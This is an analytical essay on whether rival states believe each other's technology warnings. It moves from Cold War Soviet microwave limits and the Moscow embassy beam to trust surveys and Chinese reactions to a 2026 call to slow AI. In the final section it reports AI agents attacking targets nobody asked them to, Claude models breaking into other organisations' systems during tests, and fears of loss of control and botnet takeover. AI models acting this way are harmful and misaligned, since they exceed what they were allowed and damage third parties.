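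The experiment, Project Pandora, exposed monkeys to an imitation of the Moscow signal at up to 4 or 5 milliwatts, roughly a thousand times as strong as the real beam. In December 1968 its first lead researcher, Major Joseph Sharp, reported that after 11 to 21 days of exposure two monkeys had become worse at tasks they already knew, and that both later recovered. His successor, Major James McIlwain, tested other monkeys at similar and higher strengths and found no effect.

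Joseph Kubis, a psychologist on the project's advisory committee, tried to reconcile the two results. He found that the researchers had used too few animals and no comparison group, and that equipment failures might have disturbed the monkeys more than the microwaves did. The committee concluded that the work could not answer the question, and the project ended in March 1970. Koslov found similar faults in Soviet research, so the side that was ahead evidently ran poor experiments on weak microwaves too.

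Pandora's advisers also arranged a study of sailors on the aircraft carrier Saratoga, some of whom worked on deck near the ship's radar. Researchers found no significant differences in performance, psychology or physical health among sailors with high, low and no exposure. Most readings on deck were below a third of a milliwatt. The Navy had expected up to 10 milliwatts, so the study was a weaker test of the American limit than planned. But a third of a milliwatt is more than 30 times the Soviet limit for workers, and the study should have detected a large, rapid effect at such levels.

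A third study looked for damaged chromosomes in blood samples from embassy staff and their families. The State Department called it the "Moscow Viral Study" so that employees would not worry about its real subject. Its director judged 43% of the exposed people to be at high or suspected risk, but also 38% of the unexposed comparison group. Three outside specialists rejected his conclusions, one because the slides were of poor quality.

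The Soviet research had a wider influence in the United States than these projects suggest. According to *Soviet and Eastern European research on biological effects of microwave radiation*, a review of work published since 1976, the sheer volume of data from the East was an important driving force behind American concern and research. With so many American radar operators, Washington would have had reason to check the Soviet studies even if it thought there was only a small chance they were right.

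### What later research supports

The State Department told embassy staff about the beam only in 1976, when it decided to put up protective screens. By then the strongest reading had reached 18 microwatts. Many employees were frightened. Koslov, who went to Moscow with a team that year, recalls trying to calm individual fears for at least two years afterwards.

Moscow staff had on average 41% more lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, than other foreign service personnel. The researcher in charge thought the most likely cause was a mild infection. Counts were just as high in people who arrived after the screens went up and in people who worked in the least exposed offices, and they fell sharply after August 1977, while the beam was still on.

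In the largest study, from 1978, Johns Hopkins University researchers traced 1,719 employees who had served in Moscow and 2,460 who had served at eight other American posts in Eastern Europe. After adjustment for age, the Moscow group had 47% of the deaths expected from the general population, and the other group had 59%. Moscow staff reported more of some complaints, such as depression and irritability, but these were more common among the people least exposed to the beam. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the beam had harmed anyone.

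Elwood, in *Review of Microwave Weapons in the Cold War*, reviewed the evidence again and also found no difference in total deaths or cancer deaths. Martínez, in *Health effects of microwave radiation*, disagrees and thinks the Johns Hopkins study left many questions open. He notes that in 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed radiofrequency fields, which include microwaves, as a possible cause of cancer, and he argues that newer animal experiments may justify a stronger label.

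The embassy studies provide almost no evidence about which country had the better limit. In most of the exposed rooms, staff received 1 to 3 microwatts, which was within the Soviet limit for workers and thousands of times below the American one. Staff would be expected to stay healthy at that exposure whichever limit was right, and the studies found that they did. The result counts a little against the Soviet limit of 1 microwatt for the public, but Soviet officials meant that limit to prevent any effect at all, not just serious illness.

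The dispute was really about exposures between 10 microwatts and 10 milliwatts. Koslov's summary of the evidence in 1981 runs roughly as follows:

| Exposure per square centimetre | What researchers had found |
|---|---|
| Above 100 milliwatts | Definite damage from heat |
| 10 to 100 milliwatts | Heat stress, and abnormal development in some animals |
| 1 to 10 milliwatts | Reports of abnormal development and of changes in the blood, with weak statistics |
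| 0.1 to 1 milliwatt | Mostly disputed effects, though several laboratories had confirmed a subtle one in brain tissue |
| Below 0.1 milliwatt | No significant reports of hazardous effects |

On this evidence, the Soviet limits were far stricter than any known hazard required, but the American limit was at the top of the range that most worried researchers. The Soviet warning probably overstated the danger of weak microwaves, but it had some merit as a criticism of American practice.

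By then the two sides were moving closer together. Sweden had adopted a limit of 1 milliwatt for workers, and the American standards institute was considering a limit that would be about the same at the frequency the human body absorbs best. The Soviet environmental authorities had recommended a temporary public limit of 5 microwatts, up from 1. Scientists from the two blocs had also begun to attend each other's conferences, and the American and Soviet governments had started a joint research programme. *Trends in nonionizing electomagnetic radiation bioeffects research and related occupational health aspects*, a review of the period, predicted that such contact would help resolve differences in doctrine, method and interpretation.

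### A suspected plan to handicap the West

Some Americans also doubted Soviet sincerity. Kheel (2024), in *Military dictates safety levels for Radiofrequncy Microwave Radiation*, reproduces excerpts from what she describes as a 1976 American military report on microwave research in communist countries. According to these excerpts, strict limits could hurt industry and military operations in the West, which the report treats as more advanced. Communist governments, meanwhile, might announce such limits but exempt their own armed forces, gaining an advantage in electronic warfare.

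Kheel thinks today's limits are too loose, and she took the excerpts from another critic, so they may not represent what most American officials believed. But they contain the full argument for doubting the sincerity of a side that is behind. The writers think their own side is ahead and would therefore lose more under equal rules, and they suspect that the other side would cheat.

Koslov had heard that Soviet industrial organisations, including companies that wanted to make microwave ovens, were pressing the Academy of Sciences to re-examine the strict limits in the hope of loosening them. Factories would have had little reason to object to limits that were only for show, so this suggests that the limits burdened industry to some extent. It doesn't show whether the Soviet armed forces obeyed them, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

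The embassy beam is ambiguous evidence of whether the Soviet government believed microwaves were dangerous. The Senate committee's chairman wrote that the beam had stayed within the Soviet limit for public exposure, but by Koslov's figures it exceeded that limit and, at 18 microwatts, the limit for workers too. A government that deliberately exposes people to microwaves above its own limits may not believe in the danger, or it may believe in it and not much care what happens to a rival's diplomats.

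### Motives on both sides

The United States had its own reasons to want microwaves to be harmless. According to the same excerpts, the Soviet limit could force Western industries to make expensive changes and leave some products too costly to sell. Magda Havas, the critic from whom Kheel took the excerpts, argues that guidelines fail to protect the public largely because of the American military's distrust and power.

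She may be right about why officials resisted a stricter limit. But neither their motives nor the suspected Soviet plan shows whether exposures below the American limit hurt anyone.

A suspicious listener will find a plausible motive wherever the speaker stands and whatever it claims:

| | Calls the technology dangerous | Calls it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is ahead | To stop others from catching up | To go on using and selling what it has |
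| Speaker is behind | To slow the leader or raise its costs | To go on catching up without restrictions |

Every box in this table contains a motive, so finding that a speaker has one is weak evidence about the danger. The listener would also have found a motive if the speaker had claimed the opposite. A listener who discounts every warning that has a motive behind it will ignore all of them, including the true ones.

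The remedy a lagging side proposes, like the one a leader proposes, gives some idea of how strong its motive to deceive is. The Soviet limit applied to Soviet workers, so using it to deceive the West would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, whatever it might have cost the West to copy it.

In the dispute over the embassy, the two governments swapped positions on the danger of microwaves. Headlines in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation* (2022) quote President Ford telling Leonid Brezhnev that the microwaves posed "unacceptable potential hazards" to American employees, although the strongest beam recorded at the embassy was more than 500 times weaker than the American limit. The Soviet foreign minister, whose government had the stricter limits, called the matter an "imaginary issue". Soviet officials had also reassured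 the Americans that any radiation was a tiny fraction of the level the United States itself considered dangerous.

Both governments had interests that would explain this. Washington wanted the beam turned off whatever it was for, and Moscow didn't want to admit to anything. But Ford could have been sincere. He described the hazards as potential, and American scientists could not rule them out because Project Pandora had ended without an answer.

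## How publics, officials and scientists judge foreign claims

The embassy dispute can't show how Americans would have judged the Soviet microwave limits if a friendly country had set them. Researchers can test that sort of question in an experiment by giving everyone the same text and changing only the source it names. Psychologists have long used this method, and researchers have more recently asked people how much they trust rival governments and their AI.

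None of the studies described here varies a rival's perceived lead and then measures whether people believe its warning. They measure related things, such as respect for a country or trust in its products, which are easy to mistake for belief in what it says.

### The same text from a different source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, compared people's responses to trusted and distrusted sources. According to the textbook *Persuasion and attitude change*, they told one group of readers that an article about nuclear submarines came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, and another group that it came from an eminent nuclear physicist. The source made a big difference to readers' attitudes at first, but a month later the difference had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had stopped connecting the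 content with its source, so their original scepticism faded.

Bayes' rule can reproduce this pattern. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 20% belief in a claim and gives Pravda a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the physicist a ratio of 9. Belief rises to 23% after hearing the claim from Pravda, or to 69% after hearing it from the physicist. If the reader later forgets the source and treats the claim as coming from an average one, with a ratio of 3, belief ends at 43% in both cases. Forgetting the source therefore raises belief in a claim from a distrusted source and lowers belief in one from a trusted source.

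A rival's warning that the public dismisses today might therefore have more influence next month. Distrusted sources at home can also gain influence this way. The same textbook describes soldiers who had learned to discount army propaganda films but believed the information more once they forgot where they had heard it. The effect is probably weaker in a prominent dispute between governments, because newspapers name the speaker each time they repeat the claim.

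The submarine article can't show which quality of the source mattered, because Pravda and the physicist differed in nationality, expertise and political purpose. Readers might have doubted Pravda's knowledge, its honesty or both.

The psychologists Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues showed Americans a proposal for reducing nuclear arms and attributed it either to President Reagan or to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Americans judged the same proposal less favourably when they thought it was Gorbachev's, an example of reactive devaluation.

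Reactive devaluation can be rational. A government usually proposes terms that suit it, and it knows more about its own arsenal than outsiders do, so its offer is some evidence that the terms favour its side. But the experiment measured opinions of a remedy, and someone can dislike Gorbachev's plan for arms reduction while agreeing with him that nuclear weapons are dangerous. It also compared an adversary with the listeners' own president, so it tested the effect of hostility and can't show whether Americans would have liked the plan more or less if they had believed the Soviet Union was far ahead.

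### Status and belief

Zakir Rzazade, a researcher at the Prague peace research centre PRCP, did vary technological leadership. He ran two conjoint experiments, in which people judge descriptions of countries whose features the researcher changes at random to isolate the effect of each one. PRCP's *Do military-technological advancements elevate international status of states?* reports that samples of 1,002 and 501 Americans consistently gave higher status to countries that led in AI development and to countries with drones, hypersonic missiles, autonomous weapons or aircraft carriers.

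Countries that made these technologies themselves gained significantly more status than countries that bought them, especially when the technology was new. This may matter for warnings, because a country that has built a system has probably seen it fail in ways a buyer has not. If respondents had this knowledge in mind, a perceived lead should also make a country seem more competent to judge a danger. But they may just have admired self-sufficiency. People can also give a country high status, meaning standing among other countries, without believing what it says.

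The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 raised the Soviet Union's technological standing almost immediately. It is harder to establish whether Americans then believed more of what the Soviet government said. CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's 1959 boast about mass-producing intercontinental missiles, but this does not show that they had come to trust him more. A country that can put a satellite into orbit can build large rockets, so the boast would have seemed more plausible after Sputnik even to someone who trusted Khrushchev no more than before.

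Suppose an American put the chance of Soviet mass production at 20% before Sputnik and 50% afterwards. If Khrushchev's boast had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, it would raise the first figure to 22% and the second to 52%. The American would be far more inclined to agree with Khrushchev after Sputnik, although the boast added only about two points in each case.

A fair test of whether Sputnik changed trust in Soviet claims would poll people before and after the launch about a claim unrelated to rockets, such as the Soviet claim that weak microwaves affect the body. A poll that asked only whether the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in science would measure the perceived lead, not its effect on trust.

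### Trust in a rival government

Americans and Chinese people trust each other's governments very little on AI. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the two countries. In both, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

A broader survey suggests that the distrust is about equally strong on both sides. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online in nine countries between January and March 2026. They asked how much respondents trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average answers in six of the countries were:

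| Respondents in | Trust in the United States | Trust in China | Trust in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.64 | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| China | 3.22 | 6.17 | 4.48 |
| Taiwan | 4.02 | 2.85 | 2.70 |
| United Kingdom | 2.92 | 2.67 | 1.95 |
| Germany | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.11 |
| Spain | 3.07 | 3.59 | 2.59 |

Chinese respondents trusted the United States slightly more than Americans trusted China, but the difference of 0.32 is small compared with the spread of answers within each country. Chinese respondents also trusted Russia much more than they trusted the United States, although American developers have built every leading AI model since 2023. Political alignment seems to explain these answers better than technology does.

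The question was about general conduct, which is closer to sincerity than to competence but is not the same as either. A state that people consider a threat may still tell the truth about a danger that it shares with them.

Survey respondents also rated their agreement that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. Americans averaged 5.59 out of 7 and Chinese respondents 4.89. Both groups leaned towards agreement, but a typical Chinese listener would start with less belief in this danger than a typical American. Translation and national differences in how people answer surveys could account for part of the gap.

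Believing that a technology is dangerous doesn't necessarily make people favour restraint. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to accept its military use, the opposite of what they had predicted. Each extra point on the risk scale went with about 0.1 points more support for military AI, after allowing for other attitudes. The researchers suggest that some respondents expect other states to build such weapons and conclude that their own country needs them too. These respondents may instead simply regard AI as powerful, for good and ill, and the survey data can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the first is right, a rival that convinces the public of a danger may increase support for an arms race.

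Li found that people who thought AI was good for society, and those who favoured international cooperation, trusted most institutions more, including the rival's. The Americans most willing to trust Beijing on AI may therefore be the least worried about AI, and so the least likely to believe in the danger before they hear a warning. But people can expect both great benefits and great harm from the same technology, so those who trust Beijing need not be the least worried.

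Trust in a regulator doesn't closely follow technological leadership either. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, finds that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. The EU doesn't lead in building the most capable models, so a technological lead can't explain the trust it receives. People may trust the EU because it regulates readily or because it seems to have less to gain from an AI race. In either case, they are judging its willingness to impose limits rather than its knowledge of the dangers.

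### Trust in a rival's products

Product surveys are easier to run than surveys about warnings, and they let people judge something they have used. Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on a five-point scale for capability and reliability, and separately for emotional trust, such as whether they would share personal matters with the product or expect it to understand their needs.

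DeepSeek scored 3.58 for capability and reliability, and ChatGPT scored 3.50. DeepSeek's lead in emotional trust was about three times as large, at 3.44 against 3.18. That lead was 0.09 points among respondents with low trust in Chinese institutions and 0.43 among those with high trust.

The users therefore gave the foreign product nearly full credit for its abilities but felt less warmth towards it. If people judge a rival's warnings in the same way, foreign origin should damage the rival's perceived sincerity more than its perceived competence. There are reasons for caution, though. Many respondents were students, and people who get around China's restrictions to use ChatGPT probably distrust it less than most. One question about emotional trust asked whether users would be upset if the service went down, which seems to measure dependence more than trust. The survey also began only weeks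 after DeepSeek released R1, when national enthusiasm for it was probably at its height.

Similarly, respondents in most of the 15 countries Public First polled thought China was ahead in AI, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports a net trust score of −8 for Chinese models, compared with +16 for American models and +22 for Japanese ones. A positive score means that more people trusted the models than distrusted them. But The Next Web reports that most respondents who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

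National averages can hide a link between perceived lead and trust, because within each country, people who think China is ahead may trust its models more than others do. Comparing these groups would not show that the belief affects trust, since they also differ in other ways. In the June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 17% of Republicans said the United States was ahead of China in AI, compared with 9% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to think it very important for the United States to lead, by 54% to 34%. If Americans who believed their country was ahead distrusted Chinese warnings, party loyalty might be the reason, rather than that belief.

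Beliefs about who leads also vary from poll to poll. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, 51% of the Americans in Public First's sample thought the United States was ahead and 24% chose China. In Pew Research Center's survey, 12% chose the United States and 36% chose China. Pew let people answer that the countries were equal or that they weren't sure, and half did. That helps explain why so few chose the United States, but not why more chose China. Many Americans probably have no firm view, and a trust question that depends on a view they formed while answering the poll may reveal little.

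A rival's technological progress can also change the public mood. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) uses evidence from Britain, Taiwan and Israel to argue that people prefer to buy technology from friendly countries and become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with them. News that China had pulled ahead might therefore make Americans more combative, and so less willing to believe Chinese warnings, even if it also persuaded them that Chinese engineers knew more.

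### Leaders and intelligence agencies

The public rarely decides how a government responds to a rival's warning. Officials have secret reports, direct contact with the other side and institutional interests, so public surveys are a weak guide to what they will believe. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that when judging an adversary's intentions, leaders give great weight to their personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's military capabilities, which they track closely.

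If this is right, a perceived lead should affect leaders and agencies differently. An agency that measures a rival's technology will notice the lead and may infer that the rival both knows more about the danger and has more to protect. A leader who has met the rival's leader may care more about whether that person seemed honest. The same warning could then persuade a president but not the president's analysts, or the reverse.

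The missile gap only partly fits this description. American agencies argued for years about launchers, test sites and construction workers, which is the kind of evidence Yarhi-Milo would expect them to use. But CIA analysts also accepted Khrushchev's boast about mass production, which suggests that agencies listen to an adversary's words when those words match what they believe about its capabilities.

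### Whether scientists can set national trust aside

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons privately. Such meetings rest on the hope that one physicist can check another's argument without trusting the other's government.

Some of the historical cases support this hope. The joint ozone assessment was influential in Europe partly because European bodies had sponsored it. In the microwave dispute, Koslov's objections to the Soviet experiments concerned methods that any scientist could check.

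Scientists can check a calculation far more easily than a motive. Training helped the Soviet researchers who studied the Space Shuttle to assess its cost correctly, but it gave them no special insight into American motives, and they were wrong about the shuttle's purpose. Their training probably also made their conclusions more convincing to officials.

Scientists who agree with a foreign colleague still have to persuade their own government. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, a former colleague of the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov recalls how Velikhov came to work on arms control. His research on powerful lasers interested the military and quickly put him in contact with the people who ran the Soviet arms industry. The colleague thinks this was very important in forming their view that something had to be done. By this account, they were considering issues such as anti-satellite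 weapons before President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983.

Velikhov's military research probably also made Soviet leaders more willing to listen to him. If so, a technical argument from an American physicist could have reached them through someone they already had reason to trust. As an invented example, suppose a Soviet leader gives an American warning a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but raises it to 6 if a trusted Soviet scientist has checked the warning. A 20% belief in the danger would rise to 27% in the first case and to 60% in the second. The leader would need to trust the Soviet scientist but not the United States. Because this account rests on a single recollection, it can illustrate how a scientific channel might work but can't establish how often one did.

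### Testing the effect of a perceived lead

Researchers could adapt Rzazade's method to warnings, telling some people that the rival is ahead and others that it is behind. Besides the two groups that read the warning, they would need two that did not, because news of a rival's lead may by itself make a technology seem more dangerous. The invented results below show why:

| What people learn about the rival | Belief in the danger, no warning | Belief in the danger, after the warning | Effect of the warning |
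|---|---|---|---|
| It is ahead | 45% | 53% | 8 points |
| It is behind | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

The warning from the lagging rival had almost twice the effect of the warning from the leading one. But among people who had read the warning, belief was slightly higher in those who thought the rival was ahead, so a researcher who looked only at this group might wrongly conclude that a lead makes warnings more credible.

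If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,600 people, 400 in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point difference in this example. To detect a difference half as large, they would need about 6,400 people in total.

Researchers could influence beliefs about who leads in AI without deceiving anyone, by telling one group of Americans that people in 11 of 15 countries ranked China ahead and another that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. They should then ask everyone which country they think is ahead, to check that the information changed their beliefs. They could also vary the remedy, so that some people read a call for every country to stop and others a call for only the United States to stop. If the lead-preserving motive matters, the call for only the United States to stop should hurt China's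 credibility most when people think China is ahead.

Researchers could run a Chinese version with the United States as the rival, and a smaller version with officials. In each, they should ask the same people again a month later, because any effect of a perceived lead on how people first receive a warning may fade once they forget who gave it, as the effect of Pravda's name did.

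## How China has received American warnings about AI

In September 2026 Chinese officials and commentators responded to a warning from an American company that they believed was ahead of its Chinese competitors. The warning, an essay by Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down and asked Washington to keep China behind. Because the essay made both requests, the Chinese replies alone can't show which one caused the distrust. It helps to compare the replies with what Chinese officials wrote about the same danger that week and with how Americans received the essay.

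### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

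He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

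Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI development only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He expected the Chinese projects to neglect the risk of losing control of their systems. Even if they kept control, he thought, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily.

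He therefore wanted Washington to control chip exports, tighten security and crack down on distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he also sketched four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The essay spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

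Amodei and his company had made similar demands before:

- After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.
- In testimony to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) described computing power as the only important area in which China meaningfully lagged.
- In January 2026, as Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*, reports, Amodei compared selling American AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
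- In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Amodei, meanwhile, had begun calling for AI development to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that in January he considered a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. A Chinese reader who had followed him would have seen him reverse his advice about speed while still demanding controls. Someone who used whatever argument supported controls would behave this way, but so would someone who had feared a Chinese lead all along and then saw something alarming in the summer.

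### The replies

Chinese officials and commentators responded within days:

| Date in September | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | Fearmongering and confrontation will disrupt the global governance of AI |
| 14 | China Daily, a state-owned newspaper | The American calls are a "self-serving" effort to preserve dominance |
| 14 | Xin Qiang, Fudan University | Americans fear that their lead is narrowing and are neglecting safety |
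| 16 | Ma Jihua, industry analyst | American companies want others to slow down while they keep running |
| 17 | Li Yuhua, essayist | A joint slowdown is a trap for China |
| 18 | Zhang Xiaorong, head of a Beijing technology institute | The front-runners want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers |

China Daily's editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, argued that controls on chips and equipment had not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models, so Americans were now trying to restrict software. It compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it urged the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the talks on AI safety that they had planned before the presidents'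 summit on 24 September.

Li Yuhua's essay, republished as Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), gives the fullest version of the suspicion. The title calls the slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the host planned to have his guest killed. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The United States is willing to slow down for safety, but not to let China narrow the gap.
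2. A joint slowdown would depend on testing models, monitoring computing power and having outsiders verify the results.
3. American companies already have standards for such things, which could become the template for international rules.
4. Those rules would limit China's room to catch up, but if China refused them, it would stand accused of shirking its responsibility for AI safety.

The third step is the weakest, because China could help write the rules. The fourth is harder to dismiss. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues from the American side that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to get a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. An invitation backed by that threat would look much like the banquet Li describes.

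These replies show what Chinese commentators argued in public, which may differ from what officials or engineers privately believe. State newspapers chose most of the analysts, who seldom disagreed with one another. Li's essay appeared on Huxiu, a business site that took it from an account on the messaging service WeChat, but it may be no more representative than the analysts' comments.

### How much of the danger Beijing accepts

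On the day Guo spoke, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety governance framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework raises the first of the two dangers in Amodei's essay. According to The Straits Times, it describes AI as tending towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance about whether its development "may exceed human anticipation and control".

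The framework very likely took longer than a weekend to write, so Chinese officials had probably recognised this danger before Amodei published. They may have learned about it partly from American companies, which had already described recursive self-improvement in their own work. If so, they had accepted an American warning from a source they considered ahead, before it became a public dispute.

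TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* notes that President Xi Jinping insisted in July that AI must always remain under human control. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American executives of an "ulterior motive" but granted that there were "legitimate safety concerns".

Chinese specialists had raised the subject months earlier. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written from Tsinghua University in May, Xiao (2026) said that many experts on both sides had similar concerns about where AI was heading, regardless of their political differences. Scientists and policy experts from the two countries had continued to meet unofficially to discuss loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Xiao was especially worried that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao advocates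 such meetings, and the people who attend them are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues.

The view that Beijing accepts the danger faces a serious objection. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why China hasn't tried to slow AI research itself, when its government readily suppresses things it considers harmful, even smoking and dancing in a video game trailer. A government can easily add a sentence to a framework, but one that truly feared losing control of AI might be expected to do more than call for vigilance.

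A state can fear a technology and still decline to slow down alone, because slowing down would let its rival pull further ahead. Amodei set the same limit on American restraint. Hanania's test would also count against Anthropic, since Global Times cites the Wall Street Journal's observation that the company had not paused or slowed its own work when the essay appeared. Failure to act is therefore only weak evidence that either China or Anthropic disbelieves the warnings.

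The framework's wording is also much milder than Amodei's. It says development "may" escape human control and gives no date, while he feared a disaster within a year. Beijing seems to accept the kind of danger Amodei described, but these statements don't show that it considers the danger as likely or as close as he does.

### Admissions and claims of capability

American companies' admissions about their own failures met less resistance than Amodei's proposals. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, the Global Times reporter Chen (2026) reported without expressing doubt that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Chen treated such disclosures as a sign that advanced AI was beginning to act outside the boundaries its developers intended.

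It is reasonable to believe a company's admissions more readily than its calls for rules. A company has little to gain by inventing a story in which its product breaks into strangers' computers, so it is far more likely to tell one if it is true. A call for rules that the company already meets is easier to explain by self-interest. But the admissions also made American companies look careless, which was useful to Global Times and may have made the newspaper more willing to believe them.

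A warning that a model is dangerous at hacking is also a claim that the model is good at hacking, which makes it more ambiguous. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos models among the systems whose behaviour in tests had raised such concerns. In early September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and released it, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". On 14 September Global Times listed the threshold among the safety risks that companies had disclosed, and four days later it cited the release as proof that OpenAI wasn't slowing down.

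Listeners can also accept such a claim without drawing the conclusion the speaker wants. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that named Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats. According to TVN24, he claimed that people were using these models as weapons. He evidently believed the American systems were powerful, but the danger he described was their use by "hostile forces", whereas Amodei's essay was mainly about systems that nobody controls. If the danger is an enemy with a capable model, the natural response is to build defences and a model of one's own.

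With this type of warning, a belief that Claude is far ahead can lead Chinese officials to take the danger it poses to them more seriously, but it can also make them less willing to accept restraint, since that would keep them behind.

### The lead, or the fear of losing it

Several Chinese commentators said the American companies were calling for a slowdown to preserve their lead. Zhang told Global Times that the companies wanted to write their advantage into the industry's rules, changing "from racers to rule-setters". Liu Dian of Fudan University told the newspaper that audits and testing requirements would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who could absorb the costs. Both men's reasoning works only if the Americans are ahead.

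Li Yuhua's essay in Huxiu shows that a speaker can attract suspicion without having a lead. Li attributes a different motive to each American supporter of the slowdown, depending on its position in the race. Anthropic could turn its investment in safety into an industry standard, OpenAI could put off its next round of spending, and Elon Musk's xAI, which was behind them both, could use the extra months to catch up.

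Other commentators blamed the shrinking lead. Ma Jihua told Global Times that companies want everyone else to slow down "when you are ahead and it gets harder to stay ahead". In the article by the reporter Chen, Xin Qiang had also pointed to the narrowing gap, but to explain why Washington was reluctant to slow down or tighten regulation: China might catch up even faster.

A shrinking lead could make some people call for a slowdown and others oppose one. A company that has spent heavily might want to pause, while a government might want to continue. But because a shrinking lead could explain either response, neither response can confirm that explanation. The experts in the article in which Ma appeared made this problem worse by claiming that the two American camps shared the underlying aim of containing China. If an American who wanted to contain China would be about as likely to argue for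 a slowdown as against one, then neither argument is evidence of that aim.

Ma's suspicion fits Amodei's demands against China much better than his call for American companies to slow down. If the American lead is seven months, and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, China would catch up in 14 months. A company that cared only about its shrinking lead would be unlikely to propose this, but it would have good reason to propose chip controls, action against distillation and limits that bind China.

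Some Western critics reached the opposite conclusion to China Daily's. In Britain, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked the same plan that Chinese writers were calling a device for American dominance. The two sides can't both be right about who would gain overall, although each could point to a real part of the plan.

The disagreement depends on how much of their lead the Americans would lose by slowing down, which the example above may overstate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They save effort by distilling American models, reading published research and copying proven methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six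 months' less material to learn from, so the gap might barely change and could even widen. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

If the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead, it gives up little by proposing to do so. The proposal is then weaker evidence that it believes in the danger, and China has more reason to be suspicious. Alberto makes a similar point from the Western side in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writing that Amodei's worries need not compromise Western dominance because China is too far behind. This attempt to reassure Americans would confirm many Chinese readers' suspicions.

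### Hostility and the demands against China

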